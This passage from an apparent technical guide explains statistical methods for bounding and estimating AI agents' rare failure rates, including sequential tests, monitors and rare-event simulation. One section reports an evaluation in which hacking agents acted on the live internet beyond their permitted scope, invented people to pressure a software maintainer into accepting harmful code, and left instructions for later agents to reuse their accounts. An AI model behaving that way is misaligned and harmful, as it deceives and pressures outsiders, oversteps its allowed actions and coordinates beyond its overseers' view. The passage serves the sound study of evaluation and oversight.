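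PyDSMC uses the standard, unsound intervals by default, so a user who wants sound ones has to request them. In one demonstration, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting moving obstacles. The tool reported a 95% interval of 0.0 to 0.0 for the probability of a collision, and it had already met its precision target after 1,000 runs. If there were no collisions in those 1,000 runs, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit would have been 0.30%.

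Running time is a bigger obstacle for language-model agents. The networks in the racing game took 1 to 4 milliseconds per decision. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) added a language model to a simulation of segregation in which residents move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. One resident used the language model to classify its neighbours, and the rest followed a fixed rule. Twenty simulations took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, with it. Each simulation made 61 calls to the model, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

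At 7.3 seconds per call, an episode with 20 calls takes 146 seconds. Running one episode at a time, the firm would need 12 hours for 299 episodes, 5 days for 2,995 and 51 days for 29,956. It can run episodes in parallel to save time, but it still pays for every call, and a language-model judge adds more calls. The 7.3-second figure comes from a small model on one local machine, so the firm's own figure could be quite different.

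Twenty simulations were enough for Blando and colleagues because they estimated an average that hardly varied between runs and accepted an interval up to 0.1 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty episodes of the firm's assistant without a failure would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 14%. A test also needs a rule for episodes that hang. In the preliminary checks by Blando and colleagues, one of the smaller models never produced a usable answer when it had to classify several neighbours at once.

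### An interval from published counts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of these runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

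Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%, with a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. This interval doesn't bound the failure rate of any wrapped system, because AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity and given the agents open internet access. As the example of assistants A and B showed, we can't infer from runs without a wrapper what the agents would have done with one.

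The runs also don't represent ordinary use. The agents were working on a hard hacking task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear solvable only by going outside the permitted scope. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

Pooling the seven models hides large differences between them. Nine of the 10 failed runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a failure rate of 21% (interval 10% to 36%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models had no failures in their 44 combined runs.

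The interval is doubtful even as a description of AISI's own test, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The firm's reset before each episode therefore has to cover everything the assistant can write to, not only the mailbox, because the assistant could leave something on a website and read it in the next episode.

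### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Good test tasks take a lot of work to write, so testers often run each one several times with different seeds. The evaluation of auto mode, for example, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. How much information the repeats add depends on how strongly their outcomes agree.

Let m be the number of runs per task and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, the runs are as informative as runs of different tasks. If ρ is 1, every run of a task has the same outcome and repeats add nothing. In between, the variance of the observed failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent runs, so N runs carry about as much information as

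N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 tasks, 10 seeds each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. More seeds would hardly help. As m grows, the number approaches 100/0.5, so even an unlimited number of runs of these 100 tasks would be worth only 200 independent ones. Running 200 different tasks once each would give the same precision.

This formula describes the precision of an estimate and doesn't give a sound upper limit when there are no failures. The firm could put 182 into the zero-failure formula and get a limit of 1.6%, but it would have to guess ρ, because 1,000 identical outcomes contain no information about how failures cluster.

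A sound alternative is to count each task as one trial, as with those 72 scenarios, and to call it failed if any of its 10 runs fails. If none of the 100 tasks fails, the probability that a new task produces at least one failure in 10 runs is below 3.0%, at 95% confidence. The failure rate for a single run can't exceed that probability, so it is also below 3.0%. Both bounds hold however correlated the runs of a task are, provided the firm drew the tasks at random from the population.

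If the firm only wants to bound the average failure rate on these 100 tasks, all 1,000 runs count, because the seeds are independent once the tasks are fixed. The limit is then 0.30%. A benchmark score is usually a claim of this kind, about a fixed set of tasks. The limit for the population the tasks came from is higher, at 3.0%, because the runs cover only 100 tasks from it.

### How low a rate testing can show

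At 1,000 episodes a day, a failure rate of 0.01% means a violation every ten days on average. The firm could test for this rate with about a month of episodes. Testing for a rate of one in a million would take three million episodes without a violation, or about eight years, and the firm would probably have replaced the model long before then.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. They want catastrophic failures of flight-control software to happen less than about once in a billion hours (114,000 years). *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no statistical test could establish rates this low in a practical amount of time.

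Butler and Finelli also considered combining several imperfect safeguards. If two judges each miss 1% of violations, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.01%. But two language models may tend to miss the same violations, and then the combined miss rate could be close to 1%. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates either. The firm would have to measure how often both judges miss the same violation, which takes about as much data as measuring the combined rate directly.

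Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior probability for each possible failure rate and update it with the test results. Suppose the firm begins by treating all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean episodes, the probability that the next m are also clean is

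(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 299 clean episodes, the chance that the next 300 are all clean is 50%. In general, after a long period without failures, the odds of another failure-free period of the same length are about even.

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. The firm may have reviewed the wrapper's code or tested an earlier version, and a Bayesian calculation can include this evidence. With a convenient family of priors, the earlier evidence counts as b extra clean episodes. After n real ones, the probability that the failure rate is below r is

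1 − (1 − r)^(b + n).

To be 95% sure of a rate below 0.1% after only 299 clean episodes, the firm needs a prior with b = 2,696. That prior already made it 93% sure before the test began. The test raised its confidence by less than two percentage points, so almost all of the support for the claim comes from the prior.

Prior evidence can do more when it suggests that failures are impossible. Take the exact gate that caps daily transfers to each recipient. Suppose a code review justifies a 90% probability that the gate is correct and never lets a violation through. To be cautious, the firm assumes that a faulty gate would have a failure rate only just above 0.01%, because such a fault would be the hardest to detect among those that make the claim false. After n clean episodes, the probability that the rate is at most 0.01% is then

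0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after 7,472 clean episodes, compared with 29,956 without the review. But the two 95% figures mean different things. The Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this particular gate, and it depends on the 90%, which the firm has to justify with evidence from outside the test.

The firm could defend it for a short program that adds up payments, especially with a proof of the program's logic. The firm has no comparable argument for a language model that decides whether an email discloses personal data. Clean episodes with last year's judge are also weak evidence, since the new model may miss different violations. Prior evidence therefore helps least with the judged rules, whose failure rate the firm most needs to measure.

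## Sequential tests that stop early

Under a fixed plan, the firm chooses the number of episodes before it has seen any results. With the plan that allows two failures in 628 episodes, the firm has to run almost all 628 even if the first 400 are clean. In a sequential test, the firm uses the results so far to decide when to stop. This requires different calculations, because stopping at a favourable moment would otherwise bias the answer.

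### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the firm runs 299 episodes and sees a failure. It continues to 473 episodes, where the fixed plan allows one failure, and if necessary to 628, where the plan allows two. Each limit is correct if the firm planned only that test. But an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing the first check, a 7.6% chance of passing at least one of the first two, and a 9.3% chance of passing at least one of the three.

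More checks raise this figure. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who recomputes an ordinary p-value after every observation, and never stops testing, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. The observed share of failures varies by chance, so a firm only has to keep testing until the share happens to be low enough to pass.

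Statisticians have warned about this since at least the 1940s, according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, but the practice is still common. The paper cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

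Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough causes the same problem. Budde and colleagues examined "sequential Clopper–Pearson", which recomputes the Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and stops once its half-width is within a chosen margin. UPPAAL SMC, one of the tools they surveyed, does this by default. At 90% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, the procedure stops after 29 clean episodes, with an interval of 0% to 9.8%. If one of the 29 had failed, it would have continued. It therefore tends to stop when it has seen unusually few failures. This makes the method unsound, because its coverage is below 90% for some failure rates, although the same interval is sound when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

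The firm can avoid this by calculating the number of episodes beforehand for the worst case, a failure rate of 50%. In this example, it would need 290 episodes. Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step method, which uses part of the allowed error to get a rough interval and then calculates how many episodes are needed for rates inside it. Another method uses a stricter confidence level at every check, chosen so that the total error matches the allowed error, but the calculation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs.

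### Wald's test for two failure rates

If the firm only needs a decision, it can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The firm names two failure rates, one it would be happy with (here 0.1%) and one it wants to rule out (here 1%). After each episode, it calculates how much more likely the results are under the first rate than under the second.

Suppose the firm has seen x failures and y clean episodes. If the episodes are independent, that exact sequence has probability 0.001ˣ × 0.999ʸ at a rate of 0.1%, and 0.01ˣ × 0.99ʸ at a rate of 1%. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is

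Λ = y ln(0.999/0.99) + x ln(0.001/0.01) = 0.00905y − 2.303x.

Each clean episode therefore adds about 0.00905 to Λ, and each failure subtracts about 2.303. For an error probability of 5% on each side, the firm accepts the assistant when Λ reaches ln 20 (2.996) and rejects it when Λ falls to −2.996. Until then, the firm keeps running episodes.

The factor of 20 limits the firm's probability of accepting an assistant with a 1% failure rate to at most 5%. Every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 20 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 1%. The total probability of these sequences at 1% is therefore at most a twentieth of their total at 0.1%, which cannot exceed 1. The same argument with the rates exchanged gives the same limit for wrong rejections.

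With no failures, the firm accepts after 332 clean episodes, since 332 × 0.00905 is just over 2.996. One failure raises the requirement to 586 clean episodes, and each further failure adds about 254. A single failure lowers Λ by only 2.303, which is never enough to reject, but two failures are enough if the second comes within the first 179 episodes.

A fixed zero-failure test needs 299 clean episodes to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The sequential test needs 33 more because it allows testing to continue after a failure.

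### Rates between the two hypotheses

The true failure rate will probably be neither 0.1% nor 1%. Budde and colleagues call the range between these two rates the indifference region, and they consider Wald's test sound only if either verdict is acceptable there. For example, an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% passes about 37% of the time.

The firm can still draw a valid conclusion from either verdict. Acceptance supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, with at most a 5% risk of error, because the chance of acceptance falls as the failure rate rises. Rejection likewise supports the claim that the rate is above 0.1%. Both claims are true of an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5%. But acceptance is not evidence that the rate is 0.1%.

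The baseline for measuring how many episodes the test avoids is the shortest fixed plan that keeps both errors below 5%, which has 628 episodes and allows two failures. This plan can also end early, at the third failure. The averages below are approximate.

| True failure rate | Chance of acceptance, Wald's test | Average episodes, Wald's test | Average episodes, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 420 | 620 |
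| 0.2% | 89% | 510 | 600 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 500 | 480 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 250 | 290 |

The sequential test saves about a third of the episodes when the assistant is good. It saves none when the true failure rate is in the middle of the indifference region, because the evidence doesn't clearly favour either hypothesis. The test also has no maximum length. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 8% of tests would still be running after 628 episodes.

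A narrower gap between the hypotheses makes the test longer. If the firm tests 0.5% against 1%, each clean episode adds only 0.00504, and acceptance takes at least 595 clean episodes.

### Evidence the firm can check at any time

Wald's test requires the firm to follow the test's stopping rule. But the budget may run out, or a manager may ask for another week of testing. Newer methods, called anytime-valid, keep their guarantee whatever the reason for stopping or continuing.

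Ramdas and colleagues explain them as a betting game. Suppose a sceptic wants to refute the hypothesis that the assistant's failure rate is at least 1%. She starts with $1 and bets all of it on every episode. A clean episode multiplies her money by 0.999/0.99, or 1.00909, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

0.99 × 1.00909 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

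so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, she loses money on average. Her wealth after any number of episodes is the same likelihood ratio as in Wald's test, and Λ is its logarithm.

Her wealth is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, whenever the observer chooses to stop. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a process rarely gets large. Under the hypothesis,

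P(wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

With δ = 5%, the limit is $20. If the sceptic stopped playing on reaching $20, and reached it with a probability above 5%, her expected wealth would be more than $20 × 5% = $1. That is impossible in a game that is fair or unfavourable to her. The bound is almost exact in this game because a clean episode adds less than 1% to her wealth, so she barely overshoots $20.

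The firm can therefore check the wealth after every episode and claim a failure rate below 1% as soon as it reaches $20, which again takes 332 clean episodes. After 200 clean episodes the wealth is $6.11. If its testing budget runs out then, the firm can stop and resume next month from $6.11 without correcting for the earlier checks.

If the firm has to stop at that point, it can use a refinement from *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023). The firm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes its claim if the wealth is at least 20 times that number. With $6.11, this gives a 31% chance of making the claim and keeps the total error at 5%, but the firm can't continue the test afterwards. A customer may find it strange that a safety claim depended partly on a random draw.

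### Choosing the bet

The guarantee holds for any fair bet, but with a badly chosen bet the sceptic may never reach $20. The bet on a failure rate of 0.1% makes money in the long run only if the true rate is below 0.39%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the claim "below 1%" is true, but the sceptic will probably lose nearly all her money before she can establish it.

If she instead bet on a rate of zero, she would reach $20 after 299 clean episodes, as in the zero-failure test, but a single failure would leave her with nothing to bet on later episodes. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

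She can protect herself by splitting the dollar among several bets. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, provided she sets the shares before seeing the data. With 50 cents on a rate of 0.1% and 50 cents on 0.5%, she needs 387 clean episodes instead of 332 to reach $20. But she will eventually reach $20 even if the true rate is 0.5%, after around 2,400 episodes on average.

The firm can use the same idea to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at any time. The sceptic plays a separate game against every possible failure rate, and the firm keeps the rates against which the sceptic has not yet reached $20. The sets of rates kept over time form a confidence sequence. With probability at least 95%, every set in the sequence contains the true rate, whereas a Clopper–Pearson interval has that probability only at one sample size chosen in advance.

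The upper limit depends on how the sceptic spreads her bets. If she spreads her dollar evenly over all rates from 0% to 1%, the limit after 299 clean episodes is 1.4%, compared with 1.0% for a fixed test, and it takes 449 clean episodes to bring it below 1%. If she spreads the dollar evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%, most of it goes on rates that the first few dozen clean episodes make implausible, and the limit after 299 is 2.9%.

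*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models and stops once the interval reaches a target precision. Sequential Clopper–Pearson is meant to do the same, but the *CELEUS* interval remains valid under repeated checking. The method also needs fewer labels because it chooses informative samples using approximate scores computed before the evaluation starts.

### Dependent episodes

The calculation of the fair bet used only the probability that the next episode fails, given everything that has happened so far. If p is that probability, the expected multiplier is

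(1 − p) × 1.00909 + p × 0.1 = 1.00909 − 0.90909p,

which is at most 1 whenever p is at least 1%. So Ville's inequality still holds if earlier episodes affect later ones, as long as every episode's conditional failure probability is at least 1% under the hypothesis. Independence isn't necessary.

For example, the assistant with a lasting memory has a conditional failure probability of 1% until it stores an attacker's instruction and 100% afterwards, so it satisfies the hypothesis throughout. It can reach $20 only by first completing 332 clean episodes, which has a probability of 3.6%.

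The condition fails, however, when the firm runs each task several times. Suppose it runs each task ten times, and the assistant always fails on 2% of tasks and never on the others. The overall failure rate is 2%, so the firm should not be able to show that it is below 1%. But once a task has produced one clean run, the next nine runs can't fail, and the sceptic wins nine bets without risk. She reaches $20 during the 34th task if the assistant fails on none of the first 34, which has a probability of 50%. As in a fixed test, the firm should count each task as one trial and bet on it once.

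The order of the tasks can also mislead. Suppose the firm starts with 400 routine invoices that the assistant never gets wrong, followed by 600 harder tasks with a 5% failure rate. The average failure rate is 3%, but the sceptic has $20 after 332 invoices. This doesn't violate Ville's inequality, because the rejected hypothesis is that every episode so far had a failure probability of at least 1%, and that was false. To make a claim about the population, the firm still needs randomly drawn tasks and a reset between episodes, as in a fixed test.

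### Looking for a weak spot

Choosing tasks during the test is more useful for showing that a system is unsafe. Suppose the firm suspects that the assistant mishandles requests containing hotel guests' names. The hypothesis is now that every type of task has a failure rate of at most 1%, and the sceptic bets on 10%. Each failure multiplies her money by 10, and each clean episode multiplies it by 0.909. Two failures among the first 18 episodes are enough to reach $20. She may use the results so far to decide when to switch to another type of task, because no choice gives her an advantage if the hypothesis is true.

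Zhou and colleagues developed this kind of audit for AI systems. They test the hypothesis that the system reaches a minimum score on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the inputs. In one experiment, they audited a language-model pipeline that extracts information such as housing and substance use from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each query's category.

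In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues planted a known weakness in a simulated system. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could establish it with 15 to 25 observations, but auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a pass as evidence about one audit strategy. A pass shows that the system is sound in general only if the strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists.

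### A sequential test inside one episode

The tests so far add up evidence across episodes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the steps of a single run. After each action, a model called a verifier scores the agent's progress. *E-valuator* stops the run if the scores indicate that it is likely to end in a wrong answer.

The hypothesis under test is that the run will succeed. The evidence against it after step t is

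M = (probability of the scores so far among failing runs) / (probability of the scores so far among successful runs).

If these probabilities were known exactly, M would be an e-process, and the monitor could keep the false-alarm rate below α by raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α. M compares whole sequences, so the scores within a run can depend on each other in any way. M also has the fastest expected logarithmic growth of any e-process when the run is going to fail.

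The two distributions are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier trained on labelled runs. An estimated ratio may not be an e-process, and Ville's inequality would then not bound the false-alarm rate. They therefore set the threshold using a second set of successful runs, the calibration set. They record the highest value of M in each run and choose the threshold so that, for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, at most a fraction α of new successful runs ever exceed it. They would split a total false-alarm rate of 5% into α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%. By the zero-failure formula, this takes at least 116 successful runs beyond those used to train the classifier.

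This calibration works for any score, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the theory of e-processes. The likelihood ratio helps catch more of the failing runs. But the guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new runs to be independent draws from the same distribution.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were two tool-calling systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and the model Claude Sonnet 4. The verifiers were mediocre, with areas under the curve between 0.59 and 0.70. *E-valuator* kept the false-alarm rate within its limit on all six data sets. The table gives the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

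| Method | False alarms among successful runs | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| *E-valuator* | 31% | 78% |

The first two methods exceed the limit. The last two use the same calibration procedure, so the difference between them comes from the likelihood ratio. The randomised Ville threshold also exceeded its limit on three other data sets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio.

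Stopping bad runs early can save computation. On MATH, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. Some of the accuracy was lost because false alarms ended runs that would have succeeded.

Like the other monitors calibrated on successful runs, *E-valuator* limits false alarms but not missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses to control misses instead, but the threshold would then come from failing runs, of which the firm has few. Training the classifier is also harder for a reliable assistant. A few hundred labelled runs were enough in the experiments, but on MATH, for example, 43% of runs failed. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 of the firm's episodes would contain about three violations.

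The labels in these experiments also record whether the final answer was correct, not whether the agent broke a safety rule along the way. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting harmful runs as a future use.

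## Simulating failures too rare to observe directly

Stopping early shortens a test, but a rate of one in a million remains out of reach, and estimating such a rate takes even more episodes than the three million needed to bound it. In n independent episodes with failure rate p, the observed share of failures has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is close to

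1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p episodes. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million episodes. Running them one after another would take about 460 years at the 146 seconds per episode estimated earlier.

Rare-event simulation can reach the same precision with far fewer runs. The two main methods are importance sampling, which makes failures more probable in a simulator and then corrects the estimate, and importance splitting, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies the runs that come closest to a failure.

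### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the firm simulates episodes from an altered distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. It gives each episode a weight, which is the episode's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. With N simulated episodes, the estimated failure rate is

(sum of the weights of the failed episodes) / N.

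Suppose the assistant leaks a guest's data only if an email arrives with a stranger's address in the reply field and the assistant then replies without checking the address. If the two events are independent and each has a probability of one in 1,000, the failure rate is one in a million. In the proposal, the firm raises both probabilities to 1/2. A quarter of the simulated episodes now fail, and each failed episode has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. The estimate therefore averages 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million, which is the true failure rate.

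The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. This holds for any proposal that gives a positive probability to every episode that can fail under the original distribution. The precision depends on how good the proposal is. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative standard error into two parts:

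(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the probability that a simulated episode fails, and D is the variance of the failed episodes' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, all failed episodes have the same weight, so D is 0. With r = 1/4, the expression equals 3/N, so 300 simulated episodes give a relative standard error of 10%. A good proposal therefore makes failures common and raises the probability of every kind of failure by about the same factor.

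### When the proposal misses half of the failures

Suppose the assistant can also leak data by forwarding a long email thread with a guest's details near the bottom. This also has a probability of one in a million, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The firm doesn't know about these leaks. Its proposal makes the assistant reply more and forward less, which cuts the probability of a forwarding leak to one in 100 million. The chance that 300 simulated episodes include even one such leak is 0.0003%. The firm will almost certainly get an estimate close to one in a million, half the true rate, with a reported relative standard error of 10%.

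The estimator is still unbiased, but that doesn't help here because it usually underestimates the failure rate, and only extremely rare, enormous overestimates balance this out. If one of these forwards did turn up, it would have a weight of 100, and the estimated failure rate would jump to about a third.

The standard diagnostic, effective sample size, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is calculated as (Σw)²/Σw² and gives the number of equally weighted episodes that would provide the same precision. All the observed failures in this example have equal weights, so their effective sample size is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues note that failures missing from the sample can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the observed weights look stable.

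The firm could draw 10% of its episodes from the original distribution. No weight could then exceed 10, which rules out the enormous overestimates. But the forwarded threads would appear in only about one simulated episode in ten million, so the firm would still miss them.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting divides the way to a failure into levels, each fairly easy to reach from the one before. For a leak to a stranger, the firm might use six:

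1. A stranger asks about a guest.
2. The assistant opens the guest's record.
3. It copies personal data into a draft.
4. It addresses the draft to the stranger.
5. It proposes to send the draft.
6. The wrapper allows the email.

If each level follows from the previous one with probability 0.1, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, describe two common versions of the method. The simpler one, fixed effort, works like this:

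1. Start n episodes from the beginning. Run each until it reaches the first level or ends, and save the complete state of those that reach the level.
2. Start n new runs from states picked at random among the saved ones, with new random seeds, and run each until it reaches the second level or ends.
3. Repeat this for every level up to the violation.
4. Multiply the shares of runs that succeeded at each level.

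The other version, RESTART, splits a run when it reaches a higher level and merges the copies again if they fall back.

With n starts per level, the squared relative standard error of each share is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n), or 9/n. If the levels are independent, these squared errors add up to about 54/n for the product. A relative standard error of 10% means 54/n = 0.01, so the firm needs 5,400 starts per level, or 32,400 in total instead of 100 million. Most of these starts begin partway through an episode. The same calculation can be used to compare different numbers of levels for a rate of about one in a million.

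| Levels | Probability per level | Starts per level | Total starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 199,800 | 399,600 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

If there are too few levels, most runs end before they reach the next one, but adding too many means that saving and restarting runs takes up most of the computing time.

These figures are optimistic because real runs aren't independent. The 5,400 starts at the second level come from only about 540 saved states, and by the sixth level many runs may descend from the same few emails. If success depends mostly on how the stranger worded the request, the true error is well above 10%. The firm can estimate the error more accurately by repeating the whole procedure, say 20 times, and measuring how much the estimates vary.

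### Choosing the levels

The importance function scores how close a state is to failure. Ideally, the score would be the probability that a run from that state ends in a violation. But at the start of an episode, as Yang and colleagues point out, that probability is the failure rate itself, so anyone who could compute it would not need the simulation.

For systems with a formal model, a program can build an approximate importance function by searching backwards from the failures and counting the fewest transitions between each state and a failure. This count can mislead when timing matters. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that fail only if their parts break in a certain order. In such systems, two states with the same parts working can be at very different distances from failure, depending on how long each part still has to run.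 The paper's importance function therefore uses the parts' timers as well as the list of working parts.

Nobody has a complete list of transitions for a language-model agent, so the firm has to guess the levels, and nothing in the output shows whether it guessed well. The six levels above describe a reply to a stranger. A forwarded thread goes from an ordinary email to a violation, skipping the early levels. If this happens in one episode in a million, the 5,400 starts at the first level have a 0.5% chance of including such an episode. So splitting, like importance sampling, will usually give half the true rate.

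### A modified language model as the proposal

Three papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models. Yang and colleagues use importance sampling in a method they call iterative unalignment. The proposal is a copy of the language model, trained to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for drifting away from the original. Each output's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

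Measuring the method's errors required rare events with known probabilities. In most of the 319 events used, a particular token (a word or part of a word) appears when the model continues "Once upon a time" for 10 to 50 tokens. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a run provides information even about a token that never appears. Adding up the token's probability at each step, stopping if it appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability from every run. For the rarest tokens, with probabilities down to about one in a billion, this gave reference values with relative standard errors of about 1%.

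In one test, GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, generated 50-token continuations in which the target tokens had probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed about 92 million, because the event has to occur in the sample at least once. Each proposal also took 38,400 training runs, but even with training included, the method used about 950 times less computing time than plain sampling.

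The saving was much smaller for more complicated events. When three specified words had to appear in order, the saving was 35-fold for an event with a probability of about one in 800,000. When they could appear in any order, it was 11-fold for an event with a probability of about one in 270,000. For three common words in any order, with a probability of 0.66%, the method took about 150 times as much computation as plain sampling, because training the proposal took far more computation than waiting for the event. On 10-token outputs, the method also needed about four times as many samples for the larger of the two models, which has 2.6 billion parameters, as for GPT-2 Small.

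These events are much easier to steer towards than a data leak, because training can make a token more common by raising its probability at every step. For a violation, the firm would need another measurable signal that is high for every kind of violation. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition, such as the delete command in an episode where an agent gains extra permissions and destroys data. If the signal also covers harmless episodes, the method loses some efficiency. If it misses some violations, the estimate can be too low.

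### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to splitting that needs no training. The original model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at set points. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, then resamples them so that each group has about the same number.

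Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 1%. At the first pause, 98 look ordinary and two look suspicious. The method replaces them with 50 ordinary copies, which share a weight of 98%, and 50 suspicious copies, which share 2%, so each suspicious copy has a weight of 0.04%. If five suspicious copies end in the event and no ordinary ones do, the estimate is 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups.

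In the main test, a small model continued a children's story about a girl who finds a cabinet. The rare event was a high score from a toxicity classifier. The table compares three ways of grouping, each with 14,336 samples per estimate. A gain of 2 means plain sampling would need twice as many samples to reach the same precision.

| Basis for grouping | Gain over plain sampling | Estimates of exactly zero | Effective sample size |
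|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activations, later the toxicity score | 2.16 | 2.9% | 752 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 | 5.9% | 751 |
| Random | 0.18 | 91.2% | 4,085 |

Random grouping had by far the highest effective sample size, although nine out of ten of its estimates were zero. A user who relied on effective sample size would have chosen the worst option.

Even the best gain is modest, and one of the other groupings by activations achieved a gain of only 1.01. The paper reports that the average estimates for these groupings were within 1% to 4.3% of a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. But that reference rate is based on only 13 events in about a million plain runs, so its relative standard error is 28%. Single estimates from the best grouping had a standard deviation larger than the rate.

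Liu and colleagues also tested an eight-billion-parameter model on harmful requests. In the three categories shown in the main results, the model complied in 0.25% to 3.8% of runs. Their estimates varied less than half as much as plain sampling would have with the same 1,024 samples in the category where compliance was rarest, but at least as much in the other two. These comparisons are rough because there were only five repetitions.

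The method has an advantage if the firm later broadens its definition of a violation. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the simulation and rescored the same outputs. The reference rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Weighted ensembles that used internal activations came within about 2% of the new reference rate. Two methods with a learned proposal gave 11.3 and 12.1 per 100,000, less than half the reference rate. Their proposals had been trained to find the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.

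### Subset simulation with a learned score

Structural engineers have long used a form of splitting called subset simulation, which sets the levels from the data. It scores a batch of samples, keeps the top 10%, and makes small random changes to them to produce the next batch, rejecting any change that lowers a sample's score below the cutoff. It repeats this until the cutoff reaches the failure threshold, then multiplies the shares of samples that passed each cutoff to estimate the failure probability. Traditionally, an expert has to write the scoring formula. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the score from a neural network's internal representation, using labelled examples of failures and successes.

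The first test used an image classifier that sometimes misreads handwritten digits after small random changes to the image. Across 100 images, a million plain runs per image gave an average failure rate of 0.40%. SCARCE also gave 0.40%, whereas a traditional version gave 0.96%. The learned score clearly worked better here, but these failures were common enough that plain sampling could estimate their rate to within 10% in about 25,000 runs.

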